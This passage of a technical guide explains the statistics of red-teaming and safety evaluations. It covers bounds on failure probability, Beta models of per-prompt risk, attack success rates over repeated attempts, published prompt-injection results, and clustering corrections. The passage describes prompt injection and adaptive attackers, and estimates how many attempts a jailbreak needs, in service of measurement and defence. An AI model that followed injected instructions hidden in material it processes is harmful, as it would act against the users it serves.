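The expected count can be a much worse approximation to the probability for contradictions between answers than for birthday triples. In the earlier example, the expected count was about 2 contradictory pairs among 2,000 answers. If the contradictions were scattered, the probability of finding any would be about 0.865.

But suppose all the contradictions come from an occasional odd answer, and each odd answer contradicts 100 of the others. An expected count of 2 then requires an average of only 0.02 odd answers per test, so the probability of any contradiction is about 2%, and the Poisson estimate is more than 40 times too high. The Chen–Stein bound does show that the estimate may be unreliable. Every contradiction comes with 99 others that involve the same odd answer, so b₂ is about 2 × 99 = 198, and the bound on the error is far above 1.

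The remedy is again to count the source of the failures. For example, an evaluator could count answers that contradict at least ten others. The expected count would be 0.02, which is close to the probability and is also a much better Markov bound. This also works for failures that follow one another, as when an agent breaks a rule and keeps breaking it for several turns. Arratia and colleagues demonstrate it by estimating the probability that a run of at least 14 heads begins in the first 2,047 tosses of a fair coin. A run of 15 heads contains two overlapping stretches of 14. Counting every stretch of 14 gives an expected count of 0.125 and a Poisson estimate of 0.117. Counting only the first stretch in each run gives 0.0625 and an estimate of 0.0606, which is correct to within 0.0001.

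Evaluators of real models rarely know the joint probabilities that b₂ requires, but if they have repeated a test many times, they can check for clumping by comparing the mean and variance of the number of failures. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, and when b₃ is zero, b₂ − b₁ equals the variance minus the mean, λ. The mean and variance are 0.693 and 0.691 for pairs among 23 people, but 0.824 and 1.40 for triples among 88 people. A variance well above the mean is a sign of clumping, so the evaluator should expect the probability of any failure to be lower than the Poisson figure. A variance equal to the mean supports the Poisson figure but doesn't prove it accurate, because b₁ also has to be small. There must also be enough repetitions to include some of the clumps. In the example of the odd answer, 98% of tests have no contradictions, so ten repetitions would probably show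 none.

### Lower bounds

The Markov bound limits the probability of any failure from above. With information about how often pairs of failures happen together, an evaluator can limit it from below as well. Let S be the sum, over every pair of possible failures, of the probability that both happen. Each pair counts once, and pairs that are not neighbors count too. Bonferroni's inequality says that

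P(X ≥ 1) ≥ λ − S

If a test has X failures, it contributes X to the first term and X(X − 1)/2, the number of pairs of failures, to the second. The difference is 0 when there are no failures, 1 when there are one or two, and 0 or less when there are three or more. It never exceeds 1 and is positive only when there is at least one failure, so its average can't exceed the probability of any failure.

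For 23 people there are 31,878 pairs of pairs, each with probability 1/365² of both matching, so S = 0.239 and

P(X ≥ 1) ≥ 0.693 − 0.239 = 0.454

Together with the Markov bound, this shows that the probability of a shared birthday is between 0.454 and 0.693, without any Poisson approximation.

Bonferroni's inequality fails when λ is large, because S grows roughly with the square of λ and soon overtakes it. The second-moment bound still works there:

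P(X ≥ 1) ≥ (E[X])²/E[X²]

The proof uses the clump size, E[X | X ≥ 1], which is λ divided by the probability of any failure. Among tests with at least one failure, the average of X² is at least the square of the average of X. The average of X² among those tests is E[X²]/P(X ≥ 1), so

E[X²]/P(X ≥ 1) ≥ λ²/P(X ≥ 1)²

and rearranging gives the bound. The same pair probabilities are enough to calculate it, since E[X²] = λ + 2S. For 23 people, E[X²] is 1.172 and the bound is 0.480/1.172 = 0.410, slightly weaker than Bonferroni's. The order reverses for larger groups and for triples:

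| Matches counted | Bonferroni lower bound | Second-moment lower bound | True probability | Poisson estimate | Markov upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, 23 people | 0.454 | 0.410 | 0.507 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Pairs, 40 people | none (below 0) | 0.682 | 0.891 | 0.882 | none (above 1) |
| Triples, 88 people | 0.198 | 0.327 | 0.511 | 0.561 | 0.824 |

Both lower bounds are valid however the failures depend on each other, so an evaluator can calculate both and keep the higher one. In these examples the Poisson estimate is much closer to the true probability than any of the bounds, but only because the dependence is mild.

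Now take a red-teaming set of 1,000 prompts, with ten on each of 100 topics, and run each prompt once. Every run fails with probability 1 in 10,000, so λ = 0.1. Topics are independent of one another, but when one prompt fails, any other prompt on its topic fails half the time. The 4,500 same-topic pairs contribute 0.225 to S and all the other pairs only 0.005. Bonferroni's bound is therefore negative, and the second-moment bound is

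0.01/(0.1 + 0.46) = 0.018

The probability of any failure is thus between 1.8% and 10%. Pair probabilities alone don't determine the exact value. If a topic occasionally becomes risky, and each of its prompts then fails independently half the time, the probability is 2.0%. If half of each prompt's failures are isolated and the other half happen when all ten prompts on the topic fail together, the probability is 5.4%. The Poisson estimate of 9.5% is too high in both cases.

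## Adjust for prompts that are run many times

Suppose a test consists of 10,000 runs with a failure rate of one in 10,000, so λ = 1. If every run uses a different prompt and the runs are independent, the probability of any failure is 0.632. The expected count is also 1 in the earlier example of 1,000 prompts run ten times each, where one prompt in 10,000 fails every time and the others never do. But there the nine repeats add no new chances to fail, so the probability is only

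1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 = 0.095

Tests with at least one failure have about 10.5 failures on average.

Most evaluators sample outputs with some randomness, so a prompt can fail on one run and pass on the next. But a prompt that has failed once is more likely than the others to fail again. To find the probability of any failure, an evaluator needs to know how much failure rates vary between prompts.

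### A failure rate for each prompt

In a common model, each prompt has its own failure rate, θ, drawn from a Beta distribution. Runs on that prompt fail independently with probability θ. The Beta distribution covers rates between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b). When a is small and b is large, most prompts hardly ever fail and a few fail much more often.

The chance that one prompt passes n runs is the average of (1 − θ)ⁿ over all possible values of θ. We can find it one run at a time. Before any runs, the chance of failure is a/(a + b). Each pass is evidence that the prompt is one of the safer ones, and after j passes with no failures the distribution of θ becomes Beta(a, b + j). The chance of passing the next run is therefore (b + j)/(a + b + j). Multiplying these chances together gives

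P(no failure in n runs) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

and the probability of any failure is 1 minus this product. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, write the same product with gamma functions, which spreadsheets can calculate for any n:

P(X ≥ 1) = 1 − Γ(a + b)Γ(b + n)/(Γ(b)Γ(a + b + n))

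When a is small and b is large, 1 − (b/(b + n))^a is close enough for a quick check.

If failure rates across prompts follow a Beta(0.1, 99.9) distribution, the average rate is one in 1,000, but half the prompts fail less than about six times in a million runs. About 2.4% of prompts fail more than 1% of the time, and they produce roughly 40% of all failures. If an evaluator draws one prompt at random and runs it 1,000 times, the expected number of failures is λ = 1, but the probability of any failure is only 0.214.

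If the evaluator instead draws 1,000 fresh prompts and runs each of them once, the independent formula is exact. Every run then has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, whatever happened on the others, so the probability is 1 − 0.999^1,000 = 0.632. The spread of failure rates has no effect, because no prompt gets a second run. Between these extremes, the probability depends on how the evaluator divides the 1,000 runs:

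| How the evaluator divides 1,000 runs | Expected count | Probability of any failure | Clump size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one run each | 1 | 0.632 | 1.58 |
| 100 prompts, 10 runs each | 1 | 0.616 | 1.62 |
| 10 prompts, 100 runs each | 1 | 0.501 | 1.99 |
| One prompt, 1,000 runs | 1 | 0.214 | 4.68 |

Ten runs per prompt make little difference here, because few prompts are risky enough to fail twice in ten runs. Repeats start to matter roughly when the number of runs per prompt approaches a + b, which is 100 in this example. The correlation between two runs on the same prompt is 1/(a + b + 1), or about 0.01. This is too weak to notice in a small sample, but over 1,000 runs of one prompt it cuts the probability of any failure by two-thirds.

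### Fixed prompts and fresh prompts

The table assumes that every imagined repetition of the test draws new prompts. Many red-teaming sets are fixed, so repeating the test means running the same prompts again, which changes the answer.

Suppose a fixed set has 1,000 prompts, one of which fails 10% of the time while the other 999 never fail. With ten runs per prompt, the expected number of failures, λ, is 1, and the probability of any failure is 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.651. This is slightly higher than the 0.632 given by the average failure rate. Now suppose the 1,000 prompts are instead drawn at random from a large pool in which one prompt in a thousand fails 10% of the time and the rest never fail, and each drawn prompt is run ten times. The expected count is still 1, but the probability of any failure falls to 0.479, because more than a third of the sets drawn this way contain no risky prompt.

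When runs on each prompt are independent, differences in risk between prompts lower the probability of any failure only if the prompts are a random draw that might miss the risky ones. An evaluator should treat the prompts as fixed when estimating the chance that a rerun of the same set produces a failure, and as a new random draw when estimating that chance for untested prompts.

### Pooling too much and pooling too little

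Published evaluations often report a different quantity, the attacker's success rate at k attempts. This is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of k attempts makes the model fail. If attempts on a prompt are independent, this rate is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all prompts.

Pooling all the prompts into a single failure rate overstates the success rate at two or more attempts whenever the prompts' failure rates differ. In the earlier set of 12,000 prompts, 120 fail one time in ten and the rest never fail, so the average failure rate is 0.1%. Putting 0.1% into the formula gives a success rate of 9.5% at 100 attempts and 63% at 1,000. The true figure is 1% in both cases, because nearly all of the 120 risky prompts fail at least once in the first 100 attempts and the others never fail.

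An evaluator who avoids pooling can make the opposite mistake. If each prompt's failure rate is estimated from its own runs and put into the formula, a prompt with no observed failures is treated as one that can never fail. Suppose every prompt in a group fails one time in 1,000. After 100 runs each, about 90% of the prompts have no failures, and the formula gives them a zero chance of failing in 1,000 runs. The other 10% have an observed rate of at least 1%, and the formula gives them a near-certain chance. The average prediction is therefore about 10%, while the true chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is 63%.

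Feng and colleagues measured the size of this underestimate. They took 159 harmful queries from HarmBench, a collection of prompts for testing safety training, and tested all twelve combinations of three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. They used 100 attempts per query to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, then compared the prediction with the measured rate. Estimating each query separately gave an average error of 12.04 percentage points. The prediction was too low in eleven combinations and correct in the twelfth, where every query had succeeded.

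Their own method had an average error of 1.66 points. It fits a Beta distribution to all the queries at once, choosing the values of a and b that make the observed counts most likely. A query with no successes then gets a low failure rate instead of zero, based on how the other queries behaved. The prediction starts from the measured success rate at 100 attempts, S₁₀₀, and extends it with the fitted value of a:

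S₁,₀₀₀ ≈ 1 − (1 − S₁₀₀) × (100/1,000)^a

In one combination with GPT-4.1-mini, the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts was 75.2%. The query-by-query estimate was 63.4% and the Beta estimate was 74.3%. The method also works with fewer queries, although the average error rises to 2.9 points with only 40.

The same formula can be inverted to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. For a 95% success rate, Feng and colleagues predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

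Evaluators of safer models should be careful with these results. The lowest measured success rate at 1,000 attempts was 72%, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method predicts failures that remain rare. The method also tended to underestimate risk, with nine of the twelve predictions too low, one by six points. The values of a and b were fitted to one attack method, model, judge and set of queries, so they may not hold if any of these changes.

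### Why the average rises so slowly

For one prompt, the chance of passing k independent runs is (1 − p)^k. This falls exponentially, so doubling the number of runs squares it. In the formula from Feng and colleagues, the share of queries with no success falls much more slowly, as a power law proportional to k^(−a). Other researchers had already seen power laws in data on repeated attempts to solve mathematics problems and to get past safety training.

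*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two patterns fit together. After k runs, nearly all prompts with a failure rate well above 1/k have failed at least once, while few with a rate well below 1/k have. The share of prompts with no failures is therefore roughly the share whose rate is below 1/k. If the share with a rate below a small number x is proportional to x^a, as it is for a Beta distribution, then the share with no failures shrinks in proportion to (1/k)^a.

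Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the connection holds in both directions. If the average follows a power law, the distribution of failure rates must have a matching tail of very small values. For Beta(0.1, 99.9), this tail is so heavy that, once n is large, multiplying the number of runs by ten reduces the share of prompts with no failures by only about a fifth.

They checked the explanation against existing data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 HarmBench prompts. For every model, the gap between the success rate and 100% shrank exponentially with more attempts on individual problems and prompts, while the averages mostly followed power laws. Llama 3 8B was an exception, as its average success rate rose faster than any power law would allow. Every prompt in its data had at least one success within the available attempts, so no tail of very safe prompts slowed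 the average.

The upper end of the distribution matters too. In these data the riskiest prompt often had a failure rate of only 1% or 10%, but a standard Beta distribution extends to 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues got good fits only after adding a third parameter for the maximum failure rate.

The tail is also the hardest part to measure. With 100 runs per prompt, an evaluator can't distinguish a prompt that fails one time in 10,000 from one that never fails. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore count the prompts with no failures and fit a distribution that puts the right share of prompts in the range too low to measure. In simulations, their method estimated the exponent of the power law with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the success rates. But the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution within that range. If some prompts never fail, the success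 rate will level off below 100%, and a fitted power law will overstate it at large k.

### Published success rates

Developers have published success rates by number of attempts mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent processes. We can use these rates to test whether attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38.2% at ten attempts, which is fairly close to the reported rate, and 99.2% at 100, which is far above it.

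Differences between scenarios can explain the gap. Suppose 63% of the scenarios have a 7.5% chance of a successful attack on each attempt and the other 37% have no chance. The success rates at one, ten and 100 attempts would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as reported. A Beta distribution fitted to the reported rates at one and ten attempts does worse, predicting about 85% at 100. Three rates aren't enough to establish how the scenarios actually differ, and the choice of model affects extrapolation. At 1,000 attempts, the two-group model still predicts 63%, while a power law through the last two reported rates predicts 79%.

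According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, Gray Swan collected the attacks from a contest in which expert red teamers refined their strategies against leading models. Gray Swan then selected a subset that had worked on several models. Because the attacks were chosen for their strength, the 4.7% is not the rate at which Opus 4.5 would fail on ordinary malicious content.

By the time of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's models were close to the best possible score on that benchmark, and the company had replaced it with a harder one, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI). IPI has 28 scenarios and builds on a public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). According to Anthropic's card for Opus 5, its 1,130 attacks were again selected because they transferred well between models. The card also reports tests with an adaptive attacker, an automated system that uses earlier results to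 improve its attacks and gets 200 attempts at each scenario.

The table compares the published rates with those expected from the average success rate per attempt if attempts were independent. The Opus 4.5 coding figures are for the model without extended thinking, while the adaptive tests of Opus 5 used extended thinking.

| Model and test | Attacks | Attempts (k) | Average per attempt | Reported at k | Predicted by independence |
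|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | Preselected | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | Preselected | 100 | 4.7% | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | Adaptive | 200 | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75.5% |
| Opus 5, IPI | Preselected | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI | Preselected | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | Preselected | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | Adaptive | 200 | 0.56% | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 67.5% |
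| Opus 5, computer use | Adaptive | 200 | 0.54% | 7.1% (1 of 14) | 66.1% |

Assuming the attempts are independent overstates the success rate in every row. The gap is small for Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark, partly because the expected number of successes in 15 attempts is only 0.03. Rounding also affects that prediction, because a rate reported as 0.2% could be as low as 0.15%, which would lower the prediction to 2.2%.

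The last two rows show that similar average success rates can hide very different patterns. The attacker succeeded on 0.56% of attempts in the coding test and 0.54% in the computer-use test. In the coding test, about 45 successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios. In the computer-use test, all 15 or so successes came from a single scenario, and the other 13 scenarios had none in 2,600 attempts.

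Adaptive attempts are not independent, even within one scenario. An attacker who learns from failures should do better on later attempts, which would push the success rate at 200 attempts above what one would predict from the first. An attacker may also reuse something that works, which would add successes without adding scenarios. One cannot tell from the totals how much of the clumping comes from reuse and how much from differences between scenarios.

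The average and the success rate at k can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard that checks incoming material for injected instructions, the attacker's average success rate against Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they show why a report should include both numbers. Feng and colleagues found a clearer reversal, in which one attack method did worse than another on a single attempt but better by the fifteenth.

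The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had no failures in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, practically every scenario would have had a successful attack by the 40th attempt.

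Public statements about newer models include comparisons as well as rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. Anthropic also calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the IPI benchmark. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, has a section on prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that these are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so anyone quoting a rate should say which version and safeguards it describes. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". Such comparisons help in choosing between models, but nobody can use them to calculate a success rate at ten or 100 attempts.

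In a comparison of safety documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic showed how success rates rose with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score and Google and Meta showed no such increase. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna in OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions. The order reverses on the IPI benchmark at 15 attempts, with 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The two tests used different attacks and scenarios, so the number of attempts may not have caused the reversal.

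An average rate still sets limits on the rate over repeated attempts. If attempts on each scenario are independent and equally likely to succeed, Sol's success rate at ten attempts in OpenAI's tests must be between 3.77% and 31.9%. It is 3.77% if attempts always succeed on some scenarios and never on the others, and 31.9% if every scenario has the same success rate per attempt.

### Estimating the success rate from recorded runs

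An evaluator who has run each prompt n times can estimate the success rate at any k up to n without assuming a Beta distribution. If a prompt failed c times in n runs, the estimate for that prompt is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Feng and colleagues trace this formula to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write code. The formula gives the probability that at least one of k runs, picked at random from the n recorded runs, is a failure. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k runs, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only passes.

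The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repetitions of the test. Any k of the recorded runs are independent, so they all pass with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all selections of k runs leaves that probability unchanged.

Suppose three prompts each get ten runs and fail 0, 1 and 4 times, and the evaluator wants the success rate at five attempts. The estimates for the three prompts are

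1 − C(10, 5)/C(10, 5) = 0

1 − C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 126/252 = 0.5

1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 6/252 = 0.976

Their average is 0.492. Pooling the five failures in 30 runs would give 0.598. Putting each prompt's observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^5 and averaging the results would give 0.444, because that formula underestimates on average when the rate is an estimate.

A prompt with no failures gets an estimate of zero, though its true failure rate may be higher. This causes no bias when k is at most n, because among many prompts with the same low rate, a few will fail by chance, and their estimates will be high enough to balance the zeros. When k is greater than n, the formula doesn't apply, and an evaluator needs a model such as the Beta distribution.

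The same numbers also give the probability of any failure when all three prompts get five new runs each. The evaluator multiplies the prompts' estimated chances of passing, which are 1, 0.5 and 0.024, and subtracts the product from 1 to get 0.988. This is much higher than the success rate of 0.492 because only one prompt has to fail.

The formula assumes that the order of the runs doesn't matter, so it doesn't suit an adaptive attacker, whose hundredth attempt depends on the previous 99. For adaptive attacks, the evaluator should count the scenarios in which at least one of the attacker's first k attempts succeeded.

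### Logs that stop at the first failure

To save time, some evaluators stop running a prompt as soon as it fails. The log then shows the attempt on which each prompt first failed, or that it passed every attempt up to the limit. The attack success rate at any k up to the limit is the share of prompts that failed on or before attempt k, and this holds for adaptive attacks too. The share that failed on the first attempt is an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, although it doesn't use the later attempts.

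Such a log is a poor guide to the failure rate of any one prompt. Estimating the rate from the first failure alone, as one in 20 if the prompt first fails on attempt 20, overstates it on average. For a prompt with a true rate of 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%, because early failures produce very high estimates.

Dividing all the failures in the log by all the attempts can cause a large error in the other direction. Suppose half the prompts fail 50% of the time and the other half fail 1% of the time, for an average rate of 25.5%. If each prompt is run until it fails, the risky prompts take two attempts on average and the safer ones take 100, so the log will contain about two failures for every 102 attempts, or 2%. Using that rate to predict failures in a fixed number of runs would give an expected count about 13 times too low.

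The evaluator can still fit a Beta distribution to these logs. A first failure on attempt 20 carries the same information about θ as one failure in 20 runs, and the method that Feng and colleagues use allows a different number of runs for each query. However, the fit assumes that runs on the same prompt are independent once its failure rate is known, and the evaluator can't test this from the log. A prompt that failed on its third attempt might fail a third of the time, or it might have failed because of a fault that will never recur. The log also doesn't show the clump size, because it records at most one failure per prompt. To test independence or measure the clump size, the evaluator has to keep running prompts after they fail. A random sample of the prompts would be enough, provided the evaluator chooses it before seeing any results.

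## Adjust for different prompts that fail for the same reason

Failures can cluster even when an evaluator runs each prompt only once, because different prompts may fail for the same reason. A cluster is a set of runs or prompts whose failures tend to occur together. An evaluator who treats 5,000 related prompts as 5,000 independent chances to fail will overstate the probability of any failure and trust the measured failure rate too much.

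### Where shared failures come from

Kaur points out that benchmark authors generate prompts from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. If a model mishandles the wording of one template, many of the prompts built from it will fail.

Some safety benchmarks also contain unlabeled near-duplicates. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured the similarity of every pair of requests within two widely used benchmarks. In AdvBench, which has 520 requests, more than 45% were near-identical to another request at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, 16% at that threshold, compared with 3.5% in its GSM8K sample. The choice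 of threshold is a matter of judgment, and similar wording doesn't prove that two prompts fail together, but this much duplication is a reason not to treat AdvBench as 520 separate tests.

Machine-written prompts have the same problem. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a safety filter for Southeast Asian languages, warns that synthetic safety data often repeat the same sentence structures, so the dataset gets larger without becoming more varied.

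Prompts with nothing in common but their subject can also fail together, if the model handles that subject badly. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, cite red-teaming studies in which failing test cases fell into several distinct groups. (A group may also be missing from the test altogether, which no correction for clustering can fix.)

A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, can affect all the runs at once, and so can the judge. If the judge misclassifies one style of refusal as a harmful answer, every prompt that draws that style of refusal will count as a failure.

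### Finding the clusters

The easiest method is to record each prompt's template, author and source when adding it to the test. The author matters because people reuse their own phrasing and ideas.

When prompts lack such records, an evaluator can measure how much their text overlaps. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) grouped prompts by type of harm and type of task, scored the overlap between prompts in each group, and dropped those scoring above 0.7. *Chain of Risk* (2026) combined seven public sources and used a fast approximate method to find prompts that shared most of their words, so that lightly edited templates would not give one source too much weight.

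Text overlap misses prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. To find those, an evaluator can convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group prompts whose embeddings are close. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) did this with more than 22,000 harmful prompts to select a varied subset. This paper and the others used similarity to discard prompts, but an evaluator can keep the prompts and use the groups as cluster labels.

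The next step is to compare failures per group. Suppose an evaluator has run 20 tests, each with 100 new templates and 50 prompts per template, for a total of 100,000 runs. The model failed 40 times, and all the failures came from five of the 2,000 templates, which had 30, 4, 3, 2 and 1 failures.

The 40 failures form 780 pairs. If the failures were scattered at random, each pair would share a template with probability 49/99,999, so the evaluator should expect about 0.4 such pairs. There are 445. In less obvious cases, the evaluator can shuffle the failures among the prompts a thousand times and count how often the shuffled data contain at least as many same-group pairs as the real data.

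The same check works for authors, topics and groups based on meaning. If the five failing templates all concerned one topic, the topic might be the real cluster. The evaluator should form the groups from the prompts alone, before looking at the results, because sorting 40 failures by what they have in common will produce some pattern even if the failures are unrelated.

This comparison can't measure the effect of a system prompt that every run shares, because no runs used a different one. To measure that effect, the evaluator would have to rerun a sample of the prompts under several system prompts.

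### The clump correction

Once the clusters are known, the evaluator can count failing clusters instead of failures. Let c be the average number of failures in a cluster that has any. An expected count of λ failures then implies λ/c failing clusters. If clusters fail rarely and independently of one another, the number of failing clusters roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so

P(X ≥ 1) ≈ 1 − e^(−λ/c)

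This approach takes its name from Aldous's *Probability Approximations via the Poisson Clumping Heuristic* (1988). Arratia and colleagues use it for the coin tosses described earlier. If a stretch of 14 heads begins at one toss, another begins at the next toss with probability 1/2, at the one after that with probability 1/4, and so on. The average clump therefore has 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 stretches, which is why counting only the first stretch in each run of heads halved the expected count.

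In the example with 20 tests, the expected count per test is λ = 40/20 = 2, and c = 40/5 = 8. The probability of any failure in a new test of the same design is about

1 − e^(−2/8) = 0.22

Assuming independence would give 0.86. The quantity c differs slightly from the clump size defined earlier, which is the average number of failures in a *test* that has any. Here the clump size is 2/0.22, or about 9, because some tests contain more than one failing template.

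When λ and c come from the same tests, the 40 failures cancel out, and λ/c is the number of failing templates per test, 5/20. The correction is more useful when the next test has a different size. With 400 new templates instead of 100, the expected count rises to 8 and c stays at 8, so the probability of any failure is 0.63. If the evaluator instead keeps 100 templates and writes 200 prompts for each, the expected count is again 8, but each failing template produces more failures. If c rises to 32, the probability is still 0.22. A value of c can therefore be reused only for tests with about the same number of prompts per cluster.

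It is easy to calculate c incorrectly. Someone might go through the 40 failures, note how many failures each one's template had, and average the results. The template with 30 failures then enters the average 30 times, while the template with one failure enters it once:

(30² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 1²)/40 = 23.25

The correct c is an average over failing clusters, in which each template counts once. The difference has a large effect on the result:

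| How the evaluator sets c | c | Probability of any failure |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes independence | 1 | 0.86 |
| Averages over failing templates | 8 | 0.22 |
| Averages over failures | 23.25 | 0.08 |

Too large a c makes the risk look too small, and so does merging clusters that fail for unrelated reasons. If one person wrote the three templates with 30, 4 and 3 failures, and an evaluator groups prompts by author, there are only three failing clusters and the probability falls to 0.14. When it's unclear whether two groups share a cause, keeping them separate gives the more cautious estimate.

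### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Clustering also affects how precisely a test measures the failure rate. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same cluster. It is 0 if runs in the same cluster are no more alike than runs from different clusters, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it equivalently as the share of total variance that lies between clusters.

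The design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965, is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all the observations were independent. For clusters of m runs each, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Each run adds its own variance, plus ρ times that variance for each of the m − 1 other runs in its cluster. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate.

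In a test with 100 templates, 50 prompts per template and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 5,000 runs therefore give as much information about the failure rate as 5,000/10.8 ≈ 463 independent runs. A confidence interval should be about 3.3 times as wide as one that ignores the clustering, because its width grows with the square root of the design effect.

Writing more prompts for the same templates barely increases the effective sample size. Doubling them to 100 per template raises it from 463 to 481, and no number of prompts could raise it above 100/0.2 = 500. Doubling the number of templates instead raises it to 926.

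If clusters differ in size, one can use the average size for m, but this approximation is poor when a few clusters are much larger than the rest. Suppose half of the 100 templates have 10 prompts each and the other half have 90. The average cluster size is still 50, but most prompts are in the larger clusters, so averaging cluster size over prompts gives m = 82. This lowers the effective sample size from 463 to 291.

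For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that a second prompt in a cluster fails, given that a first one did. The design effect is then the average number of failures in the same cluster as a randomly chosen failure, counting that failure. This is the average over failures that gave 23.25 above, so an evaluator should not use it as c.

The earlier example with ten prompts on each of 100 topics shows the difference. There λ was 0.1 and ρ was 0.5, so the design effect was 5.5. In the version with risky topics, c is 5.0 and the clump correction gives a probability of 2.0%. In the version where half the failures are isolated, c is 1.8 and the correction gives 5.4%. Both probabilities are correct. Using 5.5 in place of c gives 1.8% for both versions, which matches the second-moment lower bound. An evaluator who knows ρ but not c can therefore calculate a lower bound on the probability but can't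 estimate it.

Kaur calls using the effective sample size in a binomial formula a first-order heuristic and recommends a model in which each cluster's failure rate follows a Beta distribution. The two methods can give quite different answers. With 100 templates of 50 prompts each, ρ = 0.2 and λ = 2, the binomial formula with an effective sample size of 463 gives a 17% chance of any failure, while the Beta model gives 35%.

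Positive correlation lowers the probability of any failure for a known expected count in models where each cluster has its own failure rate. It also makes an estimated failure rate less certain. In the example with λ = 2 and c = 8, a test has a 78% chance of finding no failures, compared with 14% if failures were independent. A clean result is therefore more likely, but it is much weaker evidence that the expected count is low.

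### How much model evaluations cluster

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard correction for clustering from the social sciences to language-model evaluations. Miller tested it on DROP and RACE-H, which ask several questions about each reading passage, and on MGSM, which contains the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. The correction made the standard error 3.05 times as large for DROP, 1.88 times for MGSM and 1.10 times for RACE-H.

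More recent work has found both stronger and weaker clustering. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance questions generated from rules, about 45 per rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.896, and the effective sample size was only 127 to 133. Allowing for clustering increased the margin of error at 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. After this adjustment, none of the differences between the closest top-ranked models was statistically significant.

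*AMEL* (2026) reports an experiment on whether earlier messages bias AI judges. The correlation between results for the same item was 0.066, but because each item had about 133 results, the 8,387 observations provided only as much information as about 870 independent ones.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) has even larger clusters. It compares pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose 14 subjects are the clusters. The median correlation within subjects was 0.001, and the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair of models, a correlation of 0.036 produced a design effect of 31.5. These estimates are uncertain because there are only 14 clusters.

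In the table, the design effects for DROP, MGSM and RACE-H are the squares of Miller's ratios, and their correlations are rough estimates from inverting the formula.

| Data | Cluster | Average cluster size | Correlation (ρ) | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Passage | 16 | 0.54 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | Problem | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | Passage | 3.3 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| Maintenance questions | Rule | 45 | 0.90 | about 40 |
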